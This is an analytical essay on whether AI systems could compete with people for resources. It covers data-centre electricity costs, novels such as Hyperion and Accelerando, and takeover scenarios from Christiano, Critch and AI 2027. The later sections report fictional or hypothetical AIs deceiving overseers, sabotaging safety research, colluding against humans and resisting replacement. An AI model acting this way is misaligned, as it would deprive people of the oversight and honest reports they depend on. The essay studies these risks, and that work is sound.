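*maximum share = 1 − (temperature of the surroundings ÷ temperature of the body)*

Both temperatures are in kelvins, measured from absolute zero. For a body at 37°C (310 K) in a room at 20°C (293 K), the limit is about 5.5%, or 5.5 watts per person, roughly enough for one LED bulb. A real generator would produce less, partly because skin is cooler than the inside of the body.

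The machines would get more electricity by burning the food than by feeding it to people. Someone who gives off 100 watts has to eat 100 watts' worth of food. A power station that burned the same food and turned 33 to 38% of its energy into electricity would produce 33 to 38 watts, six or seven times as much as the body could at 20°C. A planet without sunlight might be far colder, but even at −40°C the body's limit is only about 25 watts.

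In *The Matrix*, the machines liquefy the dead and feed them to the living. The astronomer and novelist Mike Brotherton (2009) points out that this food would quickly run out, and estimates that a body provides about 100 pounds of meat. If meat contains 2,000 kilocalories per kilogram, one body would feed one person for about six weeks, so each prisoner would need eight bodies a year.

Fusion would solve the shortage, but it would also remove the need for people because, as Brotherton notes, machines with enough fusion power to grow food could use that power directly. Even ordinary fission would be enough. Dedoimedo puts its yield at 30 to 80 million megajoules per kilogram of fuel. At the lower figure, a power station that converted a third of the heat to electricity would get as much from one kilogram as nearly 58,000 people could supply in a year.

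### The AIs that borrow brains

The screenwriter John August suggests fixing The Matrix by having the machines use people as "organic CPUs", because brains can do things that silicon can't. According to a persistent rumour, this was the Wachowskis' original plan. The rumour more likely comes from a short story that Neil Gaiman wrote to promote the film. By then, Dan Simmons had already built his Hyperion novels on the idea.

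In those novels, the TechnoCore is a society of AIs that broke away from human control centuries earlier. It now advises the Hegemony, a government of some 150 billion people on more than 200 planets. It also gave the Hegemony the farcasters, portals that let people step instantly between planets. *Flesh, Steel and Uncertain Words* (Otero i Besolí, 2024) describes how much people depend on the Core, which runs their homes and transport and makes predictions they rely on. Most citizens have implants that connect them to its network, and one character says that being without hers is like being blind and deaf.

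In *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), people discover what the Core gets in return. It lives in the space between the portals and uses travellers' minds as they pass through, as Brenda Krekeler recounts in a summary of the plot. The AIs disagree about what to do with people in the long run, and have split into three factions:

- the Stables, who want to go on living alongside people;
- the Volatiles, who want to exterminate them;
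- the Ultimates, who want to build an Ultimate Intelligence able to predict everything, and would keep people while they are useful to the project.

TV Tropes describes the result as a stalemate between "spare", "kill" and "don't kill right now", which looks like friendship from the outside. The AIs also quarrel over resources in a dispute that has little to do with people. One of them, Ummon, expects the Ultimate Intelligence to feed on Ummon's data and energy until nothing of Ummon remains. Ummon therefore has the same reason to resist its successor as Omohundro's chess robot has to resist shutdown.

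The Core eventually attacks dozens of worlds with ships disguised as those of the Ousters, people who live in deep space and distrust the Core. It then offers the Hegemony a weapon to use against the Ousters and shelter in underground labyrinths. It actually plans to kill nearly everyone and keep a few million people in the labyrinths as processors.

Meina Gladstone, who leads the Hegemony, works this out and orders the destruction of the portals, which ends the invasion and cripples the Core. Unlike the settlers in "Autofac", she has a working off switch, but using it is a catastrophe. Thousands die in transit, and millions die in homes that have no other way in or out. Parents who had gone to work on another planet are now eleven years' travel from their children, even if they can find a ship. Gladstone gives herself up to crowds on the capital planet who want someone to blame, and dies.

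### A brain against a chip

Whether borrowing brains would be worthwhile depends on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knows. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second for matching the tasks a brain performs, and concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> is more likely than not to be enough. Estimates for simulating the brain itself are much higher. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) puts a simulation of firing neurons at about 10<sup>18</sup>, and one that includes each cell's electrical behaviour in detail at about 10<sup>22</sup>. These higher figures are a poor guide to how useful a brain would be as a processor, because simulating a device in detail can take far more computing than the device itself does, as it would for a pocket calculator simulated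 transistor by transistor.

A brain runs on about 20 watts. Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, performs about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 16-bit precision and uses about 1,000 watts. The comparison looks like this, first for a brain on its own and then with the 100 watts that the whole body needs:

| Brain's operations per second | Per watt, brain alone (20 W) | Per watt, whole body (100 W) |
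|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | chip 4.5 times better | chip 22 times better |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | brain 22 times better | person 4.4 times better |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | brain 2,200 times better | person 440 times better |

On the middle estimate, brains are modestly more energy-efficient than chips, before counting the energy needed to grow people's food or to cool the chips. The case for using brains as computers looked stronger when Simmons was writing, because the fastest supercomputers of 1990 managed only around 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second. Chips, unlike brains, keep improving. It is also unclear how anyone could get a brain to do part of someone else's computation.

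The Core would gain little computing power by borrowing brains in transit. If all 150 billion citizens made ten trips a day and the Core held each brain for a thousandth of a second, it would have about 17,000 brains at work at any moment. On the middle estimate, about 7,700 chips would match that, and the largest data centres have far more. A few million people in full-time use would provide well over a hundred times as much computing power as the portals, so the labyrinths make more sense.

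The battery premise therefore fails on any reasonable numbers, while the processor premise holds only if brains are near the middle of the range or above it and the machines can find a way to program them. But machines and people can compete for resources even if both premises are false, because they need the same things. Most of the machines that now need large amounts of electricity are in data centres.

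### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or around 1.5% of the world's total. It expected roughly 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, a little under 3%. Only part of this is for AI, since data centres also handle email, video and banking. The 2024 figure averages about 47 gigawatts, slightly more than the machines in *The Matrix* could get from all 8.2 billion people now alive at 5.5 watts each, the most a body could supply in a room at 20°C.

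Data centres' share of electricity use varies widely from place to place, because companies build them close together and near fast networks. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put their share of American electricity at 4.4% in 2023 and expected between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. In Ireland, the official statistics office put the share at 22% in 2024. In Virginia it was about a quarter. Households there share a grid with the data centres, so the local share matters more to them than the global average.

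### How data centres raise other people's bills

Virginia belongs to the grid region run by PJM Interconnection, which serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a future year. In simplified form, an auction works as follows:

1. PJM forecasts the highest demand of that year and adds a reserve.
2. The owners of power plants each name a price for being available.
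3. PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, and pays every plant the price of the last offer it accepted.
4. Electricity suppliers pay the bill and pass it on to their customers.

The third step explains how a fairly small newcomer can greatly increase what everyone else pays. Suppose that existing customers need 100 units of capacity and that PJM can get them for $50 each, which costs $5,000. Data centres then ask for five more units. Few plants are left, so the price of every unit rises to $100 and the total to $10,500. The data centres pay $500 of this, and the existing customers pay $10,000, twice as much as before, for the same 100 units.

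PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much data centres add to capacity costs by recalculating each auction without them and comparing the totals. It attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's costs to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Over the last four auctions, data centres accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges.

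PJM's region has about 27 million households. If they pay a little over a third of the $6.3 billion cost due to data centres, that comes to roughly $80 a year each, or $7 a month. The true figure varies between states and suppliers, and is probably somewhat higher, since households account for more of the demand at peak times than over the whole year. Families had no say in this extra cost, which is an annoyance for most of them but more serious for those already behind on their bills.

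Wholesale prices rose more sharply, from $77.78 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2025 to $136.53 a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive 'irreversible' 76% electricity price spike* (2026). The article attributes the increase directly to data centres. This is probably too simple, because fuel prices and winter weather also affect wholesale prices, and comparing two quarters cannot isolate one cause. Household bills did not rise by 76%, because they also cover local wires and other costs that the wholesale price leaves out.

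The monitor's estimate has weaknesses too. Without data centres, owners might have closed more old plants or built fewer new ones, and prices would then have fallen less than the monitor calculated. Slow approval of new power plants also contributed to the shortage. But these factors are unlikely to account for all of the cost the monitor attributed to data centres, which was nearly half the bill.

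The auction also responds to forecasts, so customers can end up paying for data centres that have not been built and may never be. In November 2026 the market monitor and consumer advocates from several states asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily and threaten the grid's reliability (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

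### Water and memory chips

Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used about 66 billion litres directly in 2023. That is about as much as 160,000 households use, a tiny share of the country's more than 130 million. The laboratory estimated that data centres used several times as much indirectly, through power stations.

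A data centre's water use can still be large for one town. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used 29% of the city's water in 2021. Residents learned the figure only after the city had gone to court to stop the newspaper *The Oregonian* from obtaining it. In 2024, a Chilean court partly reversed the permit for a Google data centre in Santiago and required a new assessment that considered the effect of climate change on local groundwater. Google dropped the original design and said it would plan one with air cooling.

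Air cooling saves water but usually needs more electricity, so a company that changes its cooling system to settle a dispute over one may increase its demand for the other.

Competition for memory chips affects people who live nowhere near a data centre. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and making a gigabyte of it takes roughly three times as much factory capacity as making a gigabyte of the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. New factories take years to build, so in the meantime every memory chip made for a data centre leaves less capacity for everyone else.

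Android Authority reports that supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of the available memory capacity (*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). As a result, the market researcher IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026. It expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14% that year and to fall further in 2027.

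Part of that 29% may come from cheap phones disappearing. If a shop sells one phone for $100 and another for $500, the average price is $300. If it stops selling the cheap one, the average rises to $500, even though neither phone has become more expensive. IDC expects shipments of phones priced under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, which suggests something like this is happening. People who would have bought a better phone will pay more for it or keep their old one. People who could only just afford the cheapest phone may have nothing left to buy, and in many countries a phone is also a bank account and the only way to get online.

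This is literally competition for compute, because memory is one of compute's three parts. In Gwern's story, Clippy takes over a billion devices that people already own. The shortage has a similar effect because it prevents people from buying a device in the first place, though nobody has broken a law.

### When new demand makes electricity cheaper

Data centres do not always raise other people's bills. Much of the cost of a grid is for wires and power plants, and is the same however much electricity people use. If a region has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a million megawatt-hours, those costs add $100 to the price of each megawatt-hour. A data centre that buys another 200,000 megawatt-hours lowers this to about $83, if the region already has enough wires and plants to serve it.

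Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found evidence for this effect when they compared American states between 2019 and 2024. Prices, after inflation, tended to fall where demand grew most, and North Dakota, where demand rose by about 40%, was among the clearest examples. These results are consistent with the figures from PJM, because a large new customer lowers prices for others only while there is spare capacity. Once that runs out, as it has in PJM, the new demand raises prices. Howland (2026), in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, reports that PJM's July auction reached the highest price allowed and still left a larger gap in the reserve.

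Data centres could also use less power when capacity is scarce. Grids are built to meet demand on a few very hot or very cold days, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their maximum annual use, equivalent to about 22 hours at full power. The calculation leaves out bottlenecks in the power lines, so the real figure is probably lower. A data centre can pause AI training for a few hours more easily than a hospital can go without power, and Google has signed agreements with two American utilities to reduce its AI work at such times. These planned reductions are very different from sudden ones, and data centres have also disconnected from the grid all at once without warning.

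A regulator can change who pays as well. In 2025 Ohio's utility commission ordered new data centres in the area served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they sign up for, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. Requests for new connections there then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. More than half of the demand apparently came from developers who weren't sure enough of their plans to pay for them. This gives some support to people who want PJM to distrust its forecast.

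### Who could stop it

In *The Matrix* people can't stop the machines because they don't know that the machines exist. Gladstone can stop the Core only by wrecking the civilisation she governs. In the contest over electricity, no AI system resists people's decisions. Companies decide how many data centres to build, regulators set the terms on which they may connect, and customers choose whether to keep buying AI services. The officials in Ohio and the judges in Chile changed the outcome with ordinary legal powers.

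Control should therefore be much easier to recover than in the stories, at least in principle. It helps to ask, as Chin and colleagues do, who has lost control and at what level. A family in PJM's region can use less electricity, but it can't leave the grid or take part in the auction. It can influence the system through regulators and elections, but these are slow. The companies have more lawyers, but real households can vote, unlike those caught between the imaginary AI systems North and South.

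Several obstacles still make it hard to get data centres to cover their own costs. Responsibility is divided: state commissions control some charges, federal regulators oversee others and PJM runs the auctions. Monitoring Analytics wants data centres to make their own contracts with power producers, which would keep their demand out of everybody else's auction. In March 2026 President Trump persuaded the largest AI companies to promise to pay their own way. But Tom's Hardware points out that the promise has no legal force and that it would take a federal law to make regulators stop the costs from being passed on. Each state also has a reason to be lenient, because a strict state may lose the investment to its neighbour.

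Capping the price does not end the shortage. Julia Hoos, an analyst at Aurora Energy, told Howland that the July auction showed a system unable to bring in new capacity, and warned of "an intervention doom loop". The price cap itself could start such a loop. It protects customers this year but gives investors less reason to build power plants, so the shortage continues and customers need protecting again.

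Some of the harm also can't be undone. The monitor called the effects on customers "not reversible", and a family that has cut back on heating to pay its bill has already spent the winter in a colder home.

A memory chip shortage is even harder to address, because no public body is responsible for protecting phone buyers from it. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's memory, and they can sell it to whoever pays most. A government could subsidise factories or cheap phones, but the factories would take years to build. Relief is most likely to come from manufacturers expanding because prices are high, or from AI companies ordering less because their own customers stop paying.

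Recovering control also gets harder as people come to rely on data centres. Switching off one that generates advertisements would inconvenience a few companies. But if it runs hospital records and payments, a regulator deciding whether to close it in a cold week faces a small version of Gladstone's choice, and may let household bills rise instead. For now, the operators also depend on people to issue their permits, maintain their power lines and pay for their services. In a fully automated economy, they might not need people for any of this.

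## People priced out by a machine economy: Accelerando

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows one family through an economy that gradually stops needing people. By the 2070s, companies without staff do most of the trading in the solar system, and machines are dismantling Mercury, Venus and Mars to build processors. This happens without a military conquest. Most people lose their place in the economy because they can't understand the contracts or trade fast enough.

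### Companies that run themselves

Early in the novel, Manfred Macx, an inventor who gives his ideas away, sets up more than 16,000 companies with no employees. Each has three directors, all of them other companies, and is a director of three more. Their rules are written in computer code, and a director can order a company to pass instructions on. When a lawyer calls to ask who is in charge of one company, Macx truthfully names three other companies. He means no harm and wants the network to allocate resources better than a central planner would.

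Then somebody automates lawsuits too. A new one hits Macx's companies every 16 seconds, and he estimates that a week of this would overwhelm every court in the United States. A week would bring about 38,000 cases. The federal district courts, which receive roughly 6,000 civil cases a week, could not cope, but the state courts, which handle millions a year, probably could for a while. Macx's companies would survive the delay better than people waiting for a hearing about their home or their children. As in Chin and colleagues' example of faked evidence, programs create work faster than judges can deal with it.

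### Economics 2.0

Decades later, minds far more capable than people's replace the market with a system called Economics 2.0. Stross is vague about how it works, except that participants trade using detailed models of what each party wants instead of simple prices. Companies that adopt it make better deals with one another, so those who stay out lose more as more companies join. Macx's daughter Amber rules a small kingdom near Jupiter that adapts too late and goes bankrupt. Self-directed companies buy up its debts and send bailiffs to extract the passwords from her mind.

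People can't catch up by working harder. Amber's son Sirhan explains that anyone who adds enough software to their brain to take full advantage of Economics 2.0 stops being a conscious person and becomes a log of bids and requests. He compares retraining for this economy to retraining as a seagull. People who have moved their minds onto computers can copy themselves to do more work, but the value of that work keeps falling.

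Refugees on Saturn keep the old kind of economy. Food, housing and power are free there, and the colony is richer than any country today, though very poor compared with its neighbours. It bans limited liability companies and advises newcomers not to sign contracts with anyone who uses Economics 2.0. The ban is sensible because limited liability protects a company's owners from its debts, and if the company also has no human owners, a person it harms may find nobody to hold responsible.

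Earth is still intact, but half-built shells of processors around the Sun are blocking its light, and plants are dying. A contract could protect a farmer's land but not the sunlight, which nobody had ever needed to own.

Amber's mother, Pamela, remembers a much more violent change. She compares it to ethnic cleansing, in which those in power herd people they consider worthless into a ghetto and then decide that bullets are cheaper than bread. Pamela is bitter and not always reliable, but the narrator also says that earlier generations of these minds were more openly hostile, so Stross doesn't present the change as peaceful. Amber's bankruptcy shows that it could have happened without violence, since she lost her kingdom to its creditors even though it had powerful lasers.

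The forum post *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* recommends the novel to people who expect a balance of power to keep something like today's economy running, though it considers such a world unlikely. If the post is right, people who hope for that balance are hoping for an outcome that is improbable and, in the most detailed depiction available, fairly bad.

### How a company could stop serving anybody

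In *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, a study of the novel, Marszalski points out that economic theories from mercantilism to Marx have assumed that an economy exists to meet people's needs. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes in *Ascended Economy?* (2016) how a company could drift from that purpose through a series of good business decisions.

His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers need to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a customer wants to drive her child to football practice. The company replaces the inventor with a program that designs better batteries, then the workers with robots, and finally the chief executive with an algorithm. Profits rise each time. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials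 between other automated companies. The business is doing well, but it no longer helps the chief executive buy a yacht or the customer drive her child to football practice.

An economy of this kind needs only two companies. One turns steel into mining robots and the other uses mining robots to make steel, so they could trade with each other and grow until the ore ran out. But Alexander sees a strong objection. The first companies had to sell to people and raise money from them, and nobody has a reason to finance a loop that serves no one. People should therefore remain the final customers and shareholders unless something goes wrong by accident.

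Slight misunderstandings could accumulate into one such accident. If 100 layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest customer, and each layer preserves 99% of the purpose it receives, only about 37% of the original purpose reaches the mine. Alexander also mentions a real case in which two pricing programs, reacting to each other, raised the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million, which hurt nobody because no one had to buy it.

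Alexander ends by saying he doesn't expect this future, because superintelligent AI would probably change everything before an economy could form around it. His essay is best read as describing what might happen if progress were slow enough for companies to automate one job at a time.

### Owning shares without being in charge

Even if people remained the final shareholders, they might not be able to make their companies change course. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning is best at goals that someone can measure quickly, and that an investor's wealth on paper is much easier to measure than the investor's real control over resources. He imagines investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world. In his scenario, their advisers eventually do nothing but manipulate them into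 believing that they have succeeded.

At first, people would correct the worst of this by choosing better measures. As the economy became more complex, they would need AI to make the corrections too, and would have to judge that AI by some other simple measure. Incomes might be rising throughout, so there may never be a time when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

Christiano also describes a more violent ending. Training may produce some systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as doing so brought them more of it. During a war or a natural disaster, a few automated systems might fail and push others into conditions that their training had not covered. If the failures spread too far for people to recover, the influence-seeking systems would have no more reason to cooperate. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems.

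In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano compares an automated economy to 100 billion employees who do nearly all the world's work. People then have no one else to do it, the employees could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them, and almost everyone who is doing anything wants the arrangement to continue.

### The production web, step by step

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, tells a story in which competition between companies leads to human extinction and no single company or AI is the main cause:

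1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Competing firms use it to sell a "management assistant" that recommends more profitable decisions.
2. Managers find that the software can do most of their job, including settling disputes between staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind.
3. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another. Together with robotic factories, they can operate without anything from outside. This is the production web.
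4. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
5. Banks are too slow for the web, so it switches to digital currencies. Regulators lose the payment records that they used to audit.
6. Goods become plentiful and cheap. Competition law looks for harm to consumers and finds none, and even board members can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content.
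7. People finally agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs.
8. The web uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until nobody can live.

The last step is the hardest to believe. Critch includes oxygen among the resources at risk, but it is so abundant that burning all known fossil fuel reserves would barely reduce the supply. Farmland and water could run short much sooner, though people would see that coming for years and would have strong reasons to act. The earlier steps are more plausible because the people who take them profit from each one.

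### Why one repaired company changes little

What Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. He gives the example of friends walking to a restaurant, who will usually get there even if one wanders off or a different person takes the lead. He retells the production web with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate in time to keep up, and the ending is the same each time. In the version with faster banks, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow richer, so strict countries relax their rules or lose importance.

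Competition keeps the process going. Suppose there are 100 companies of equal size, and one repairs its AI so that the AI consults people before any large decision. That company then grows by 10% a year, while the others grow by 20%. After 20 years, its share of the market has fallen from 1% to less than 0.2%. Closing the company would have even less effect, because competitors would take its customers.

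This example assumes that the repair slows the company down. If a well-behaved AI could run a business as fast as any other, the repaired company would keep its market share and have no obvious reason to act against its shareholders. Repairing every company's AI without slowing it down would therefore make the story much less likely.

An AI that served its owner perfectly could still harm outsiders. Suppose a company can earn $1 million by draining a river, which does $5 million of damage spread evenly over 1,000 people, including the owner. The owner gains $1 million and loses $5,000, so the AI might well recommend draining the river. A rule that binds every company at once can prevent this if regulators can enforce it. Critch wants both less intense competition and AI systems that care about people's survival, and admits that nobody has worked out how much competition is tolerable.

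### How people can lose electricity on a steady income

A simple auction shows how income growth alone could move a resource from people to machines. Suppose there is a fixed supply of 100 units of electricity a year. People earn a total of $1,000 a year. Machines earn $10 in the first year, and their income doubles every year. Both groups spend a tenth of their income on electricity, and the price adjusts until all 100 units are sold.

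| Year | People's income | Machines' income | Price per unit | Units for people | Units for machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $10 | $1.01 | 99 | 1 |
| 5 | $1,000 | $320 | $1.32 | 76 | 24 |
| 7 | $1,000 | $1,280 | $2.28 | 44 | 56 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $10,240 | $11.24 | 9 | 91 |
| 15 | $1,000 | $327,680 | $328.68 | 0.3 | 99.7 |

People's money income never falls, and they may even be able to buy more of whatever machines make cheaply. But after ten years they can afford less than a tenth as much electricity as before. For the first five years the change looks like an ordinary price rise, about as worrying as the recent increases near data centres.

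The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The supply is fixed.** If it doubled every year as well, people would have almost 10,000 units after 15 years, a hundred times as many as at the start, although their share would still be only 0.3%.
- **The highest bidder gets the electricity.** A law that reserved 60 units for households would keep those units out of the auction.
- **Machines' income pays for machines' needs.** If it went to human shareholders, people would be bidding with that money.
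- **People don't own the supply.** If they did, they would collect the higher price themselves.
- **Machines keep spending a tenth of their income on electricity.** They might become so efficient that they needed less, or run out of useful things to do with it.
- **The doubling continues.** If it stopped after five years, people would keep about three-quarters of the electricity.

Land comes closest to fitting the assumption of a fixed supply. Electricity fits it less well because companies can build more power stations, though not as quickly as they can copy software.

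### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning beyond markets. The title refers to people's slow loss of influence as AI takes over the work that made institutions depend on them. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and boycott companies, and partly because economies, governments and cultures have always needed people in order to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen what happens when institutions don't need people.

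Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Most people have money to buy coffee because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. If AI can do nearly all mental work, there may be no other tasks to move to. Employers also pay taxes on wages and must follow safety rules for staff, while AI has few equivalent costs. Students have less reason to learn a job that AI may soon do, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and more reason to use AI.

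A state funded by taxes on workers has to keep them productive and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would have less reason to listen to citizens, and AI could also give it far more influence over their opinions. Culture could change in a similar way as AI competes with human artists and even human companions. People would then hear less from one another and more from systems that succeed by holding their attention.

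Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes further replacement easier. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the more extreme one, they can't afford land, energy or food in a world that looks rich by economic measures, as in the later years of the auction. They conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

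### Could shareholders, taxpayers and voters stay in charge?

The obvious answer is to share the machines' income. Suppose that a government in the auction example takes 10% of it every year and divides the money among everyone. After 15 years people would have about 10 units of electricity instead of 0.3, and their share would never fall below 10%, however fast the machines grew. A 30% tax would keep it at 30% or more. Dividends to human shareholders would raise people's total share in the same way, but would not help the many people who own no shares. The possibility of such a tax is a strong objection to any claim that growth must price people out. But people might not be able to keep the tax in place once the companies paying it were far richer than they were.

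Oil states offer some evidence, because they too can raise money without much work from their citizens. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, and it saves much of its oil income in a public fund. Saudi Arabia has shared a good deal of its wealth but has not given its people a vote on national government. The comparison suggests that institutions matter more than the source of the money, and that it helps to have them first. It is only a rough guide to an AI economy, though, because Norway still needs its nurses, soldiers and civil servants and could not ignore them.

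Loyal AI might help people defend what they have. A household's AI agent could read contracts that people don't have time to read, expose manipulation and find other households with the same complaint. Coordination has always been hard for large groups of ordinary people, and Kulveit and colleagues may underestimate how much easier AI could make it. But a loyal agent can't win an auction for a household that has too little money. It can only help the household change the rules, which is far easier while companies and governments still need people.

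Two models from 2026, one by Lo and Zhao and the other by Harris, suggest that this defence could fail because people may be unable to tell helpful AI from AI that only looks helpful. A household that chose its agent by how helpful it seemed could end up like Christiano's investors, believing it was well advised even if it wasn't. Neither model covers taxes, elections or courts, so it is uncertain how much these could compensate.

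People could also keep the vote and use it badly. In *Accelerando*, Amber stands for election on Saturn with a plan to evacuate everyone. She thinks the machines will come for the colony within a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Her party loses to one that prefers to stay, according to the plot summary in *Accelerando I*, and her family leaves with whoever will join them.

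## Forecasts written as stories: AI 2027 and similar scenarios

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is scenario fiction, a narrative written as a forecast to make a possible future concrete. The story goes from unreliable office assistants to human extinction in five years, through a series of causal steps that almost all have dates. The machine economy in *Accelerando*, by comparison, takes decades to push people aside.

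Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a rougher scenario in 2021. It correctly predicted American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, but got many other things wrong. For AI 2027, the authors wrote one period after another until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop war games and took comments from more than 100 people. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

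The year in the title of AI 2027 was the single year its authors thought most likely for the arrival of AI that surpasses people. Most of them put the chance of its arrival at 50% only by a somewhat later date. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still not expect such AI until the 2030s.

### One vote, two endings

In AI 2027, an American company called OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up AI research. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model for DeepCent, the company that leads China's merged AI effort. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person and runs as 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. OpenBrain rewarded it in training for succeeding at difficult tasks but could check its honesty only in narrow areas. Agent-4 therefore develops the goals of continuing its research and gaining influence,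 with almost no regard for what people want.

Agent-4 stays at OpenBrain instead of trying to escape. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the leading companies own most of the processors, so an escaped copy would soon fall behind the systems still inside them. An AI that stays might come to run the company and then advise the government. Agent-4 plans to design its successor to serve Agent-4, and OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work. The evidence is circumstantial, and OpenBrain's rival DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

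In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-4 builds Agent-5, whose only purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By 2028 Agent-5 is a trusted adviser throughout the American government. China's DeepCent-2 recognizes what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two AIs have different goals but agree to support each other against people, and each warns its own government about the other country's weapons. Both governments then set up special economic zones where AI plans production and normal regulations don't apply. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month and use most of their capacity to build more factories.

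In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which both countries replace their systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. People believe it will look after everyone, but it is designed as a compromise between the two misaligned AIs' goals. By early 2030 its factories have filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months it builds around people. Then it decides they are too much in the way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

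People die because they occupy land that Consensus-1 wants for factories and solar panels. By that point they can't threaten it, and it bears them no grudge. This takes the instrumental argument about resources to its conclusion, and it needs extraordinarily fast growth. A million robots a month is roughly the number of cars that the United States makes. If output doubled every six months, it would still be only about six million a month in early 2030, which would leave plenty of room on the prairies. A thousandfold increase in those 15 months would take ten doublings, about one every six weeks. AI 2027 mentions such rates by comparison with insects and algae, and admits that all this is hard to predict. With slower growth, people would have had years more to notice that they were losing the land.

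### A treaty that people enforce without having read it

The deal between the AIs is the most original part of the scenario. Rivals find it hard to trust a promise when one of them may soon be much stronger, so Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 build the promise into machinery:

1. They design a new AI whose first priority is to carry out the treaty.
2. They design chips that can run only that AI.
3. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, and inspectors check that they do.
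4. A side that cheats when 30% of its chips are new has to fight that 30% as well as its opponent.

The inspectors come from the human governments, so people enforce a bargain whose real terms they have never seen. The mechanism requires a way to make an AI reliably obey a treaty, which is the problem OpenBrain failed to solve. AI 2027 assumes that superintelligent systems will have solved it. Each AI would also have to make sure that the other had not hidden an advantage in the design, and a much cleverer partner might be able to hide one.

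In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, questions the copies separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds a series of models called Safer, whose early versions reason in English that people can read. The government gives OpenBrain its American competitors' processors, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

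DeepCent-2, which is still misaligned, then secretly offers Safer-4 a deal and admits that it doesn't care about China. The two AIs divide the resources of space according to bargaining power, and DeepCent-2 agrees to let America overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few per cent more of those resources. Safer-4 reports the conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 gives China's leaders a false version. In 2030 a bloodless coup planned by the AIs brings down the Communist Party.

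Even in the hopeful ending, one AI betrays a whole country, and hard power in America rests with a committee of 10 to 20 people, who may or may not give it up. *AI 2027* warns that this ending is not a recommendation and relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment.

### Which steps had numbers behind them

The compute forecasts are the firmest part. Dean worked them out early, and the authors put them into the story mostly unchanged. The authors wrote the story before they modeled the dates at which AI reaches each level of ability. Moving the crucial events by a year would have required a lot of rewriting, so they mainly used the formal models to explain dates they had already chosen.

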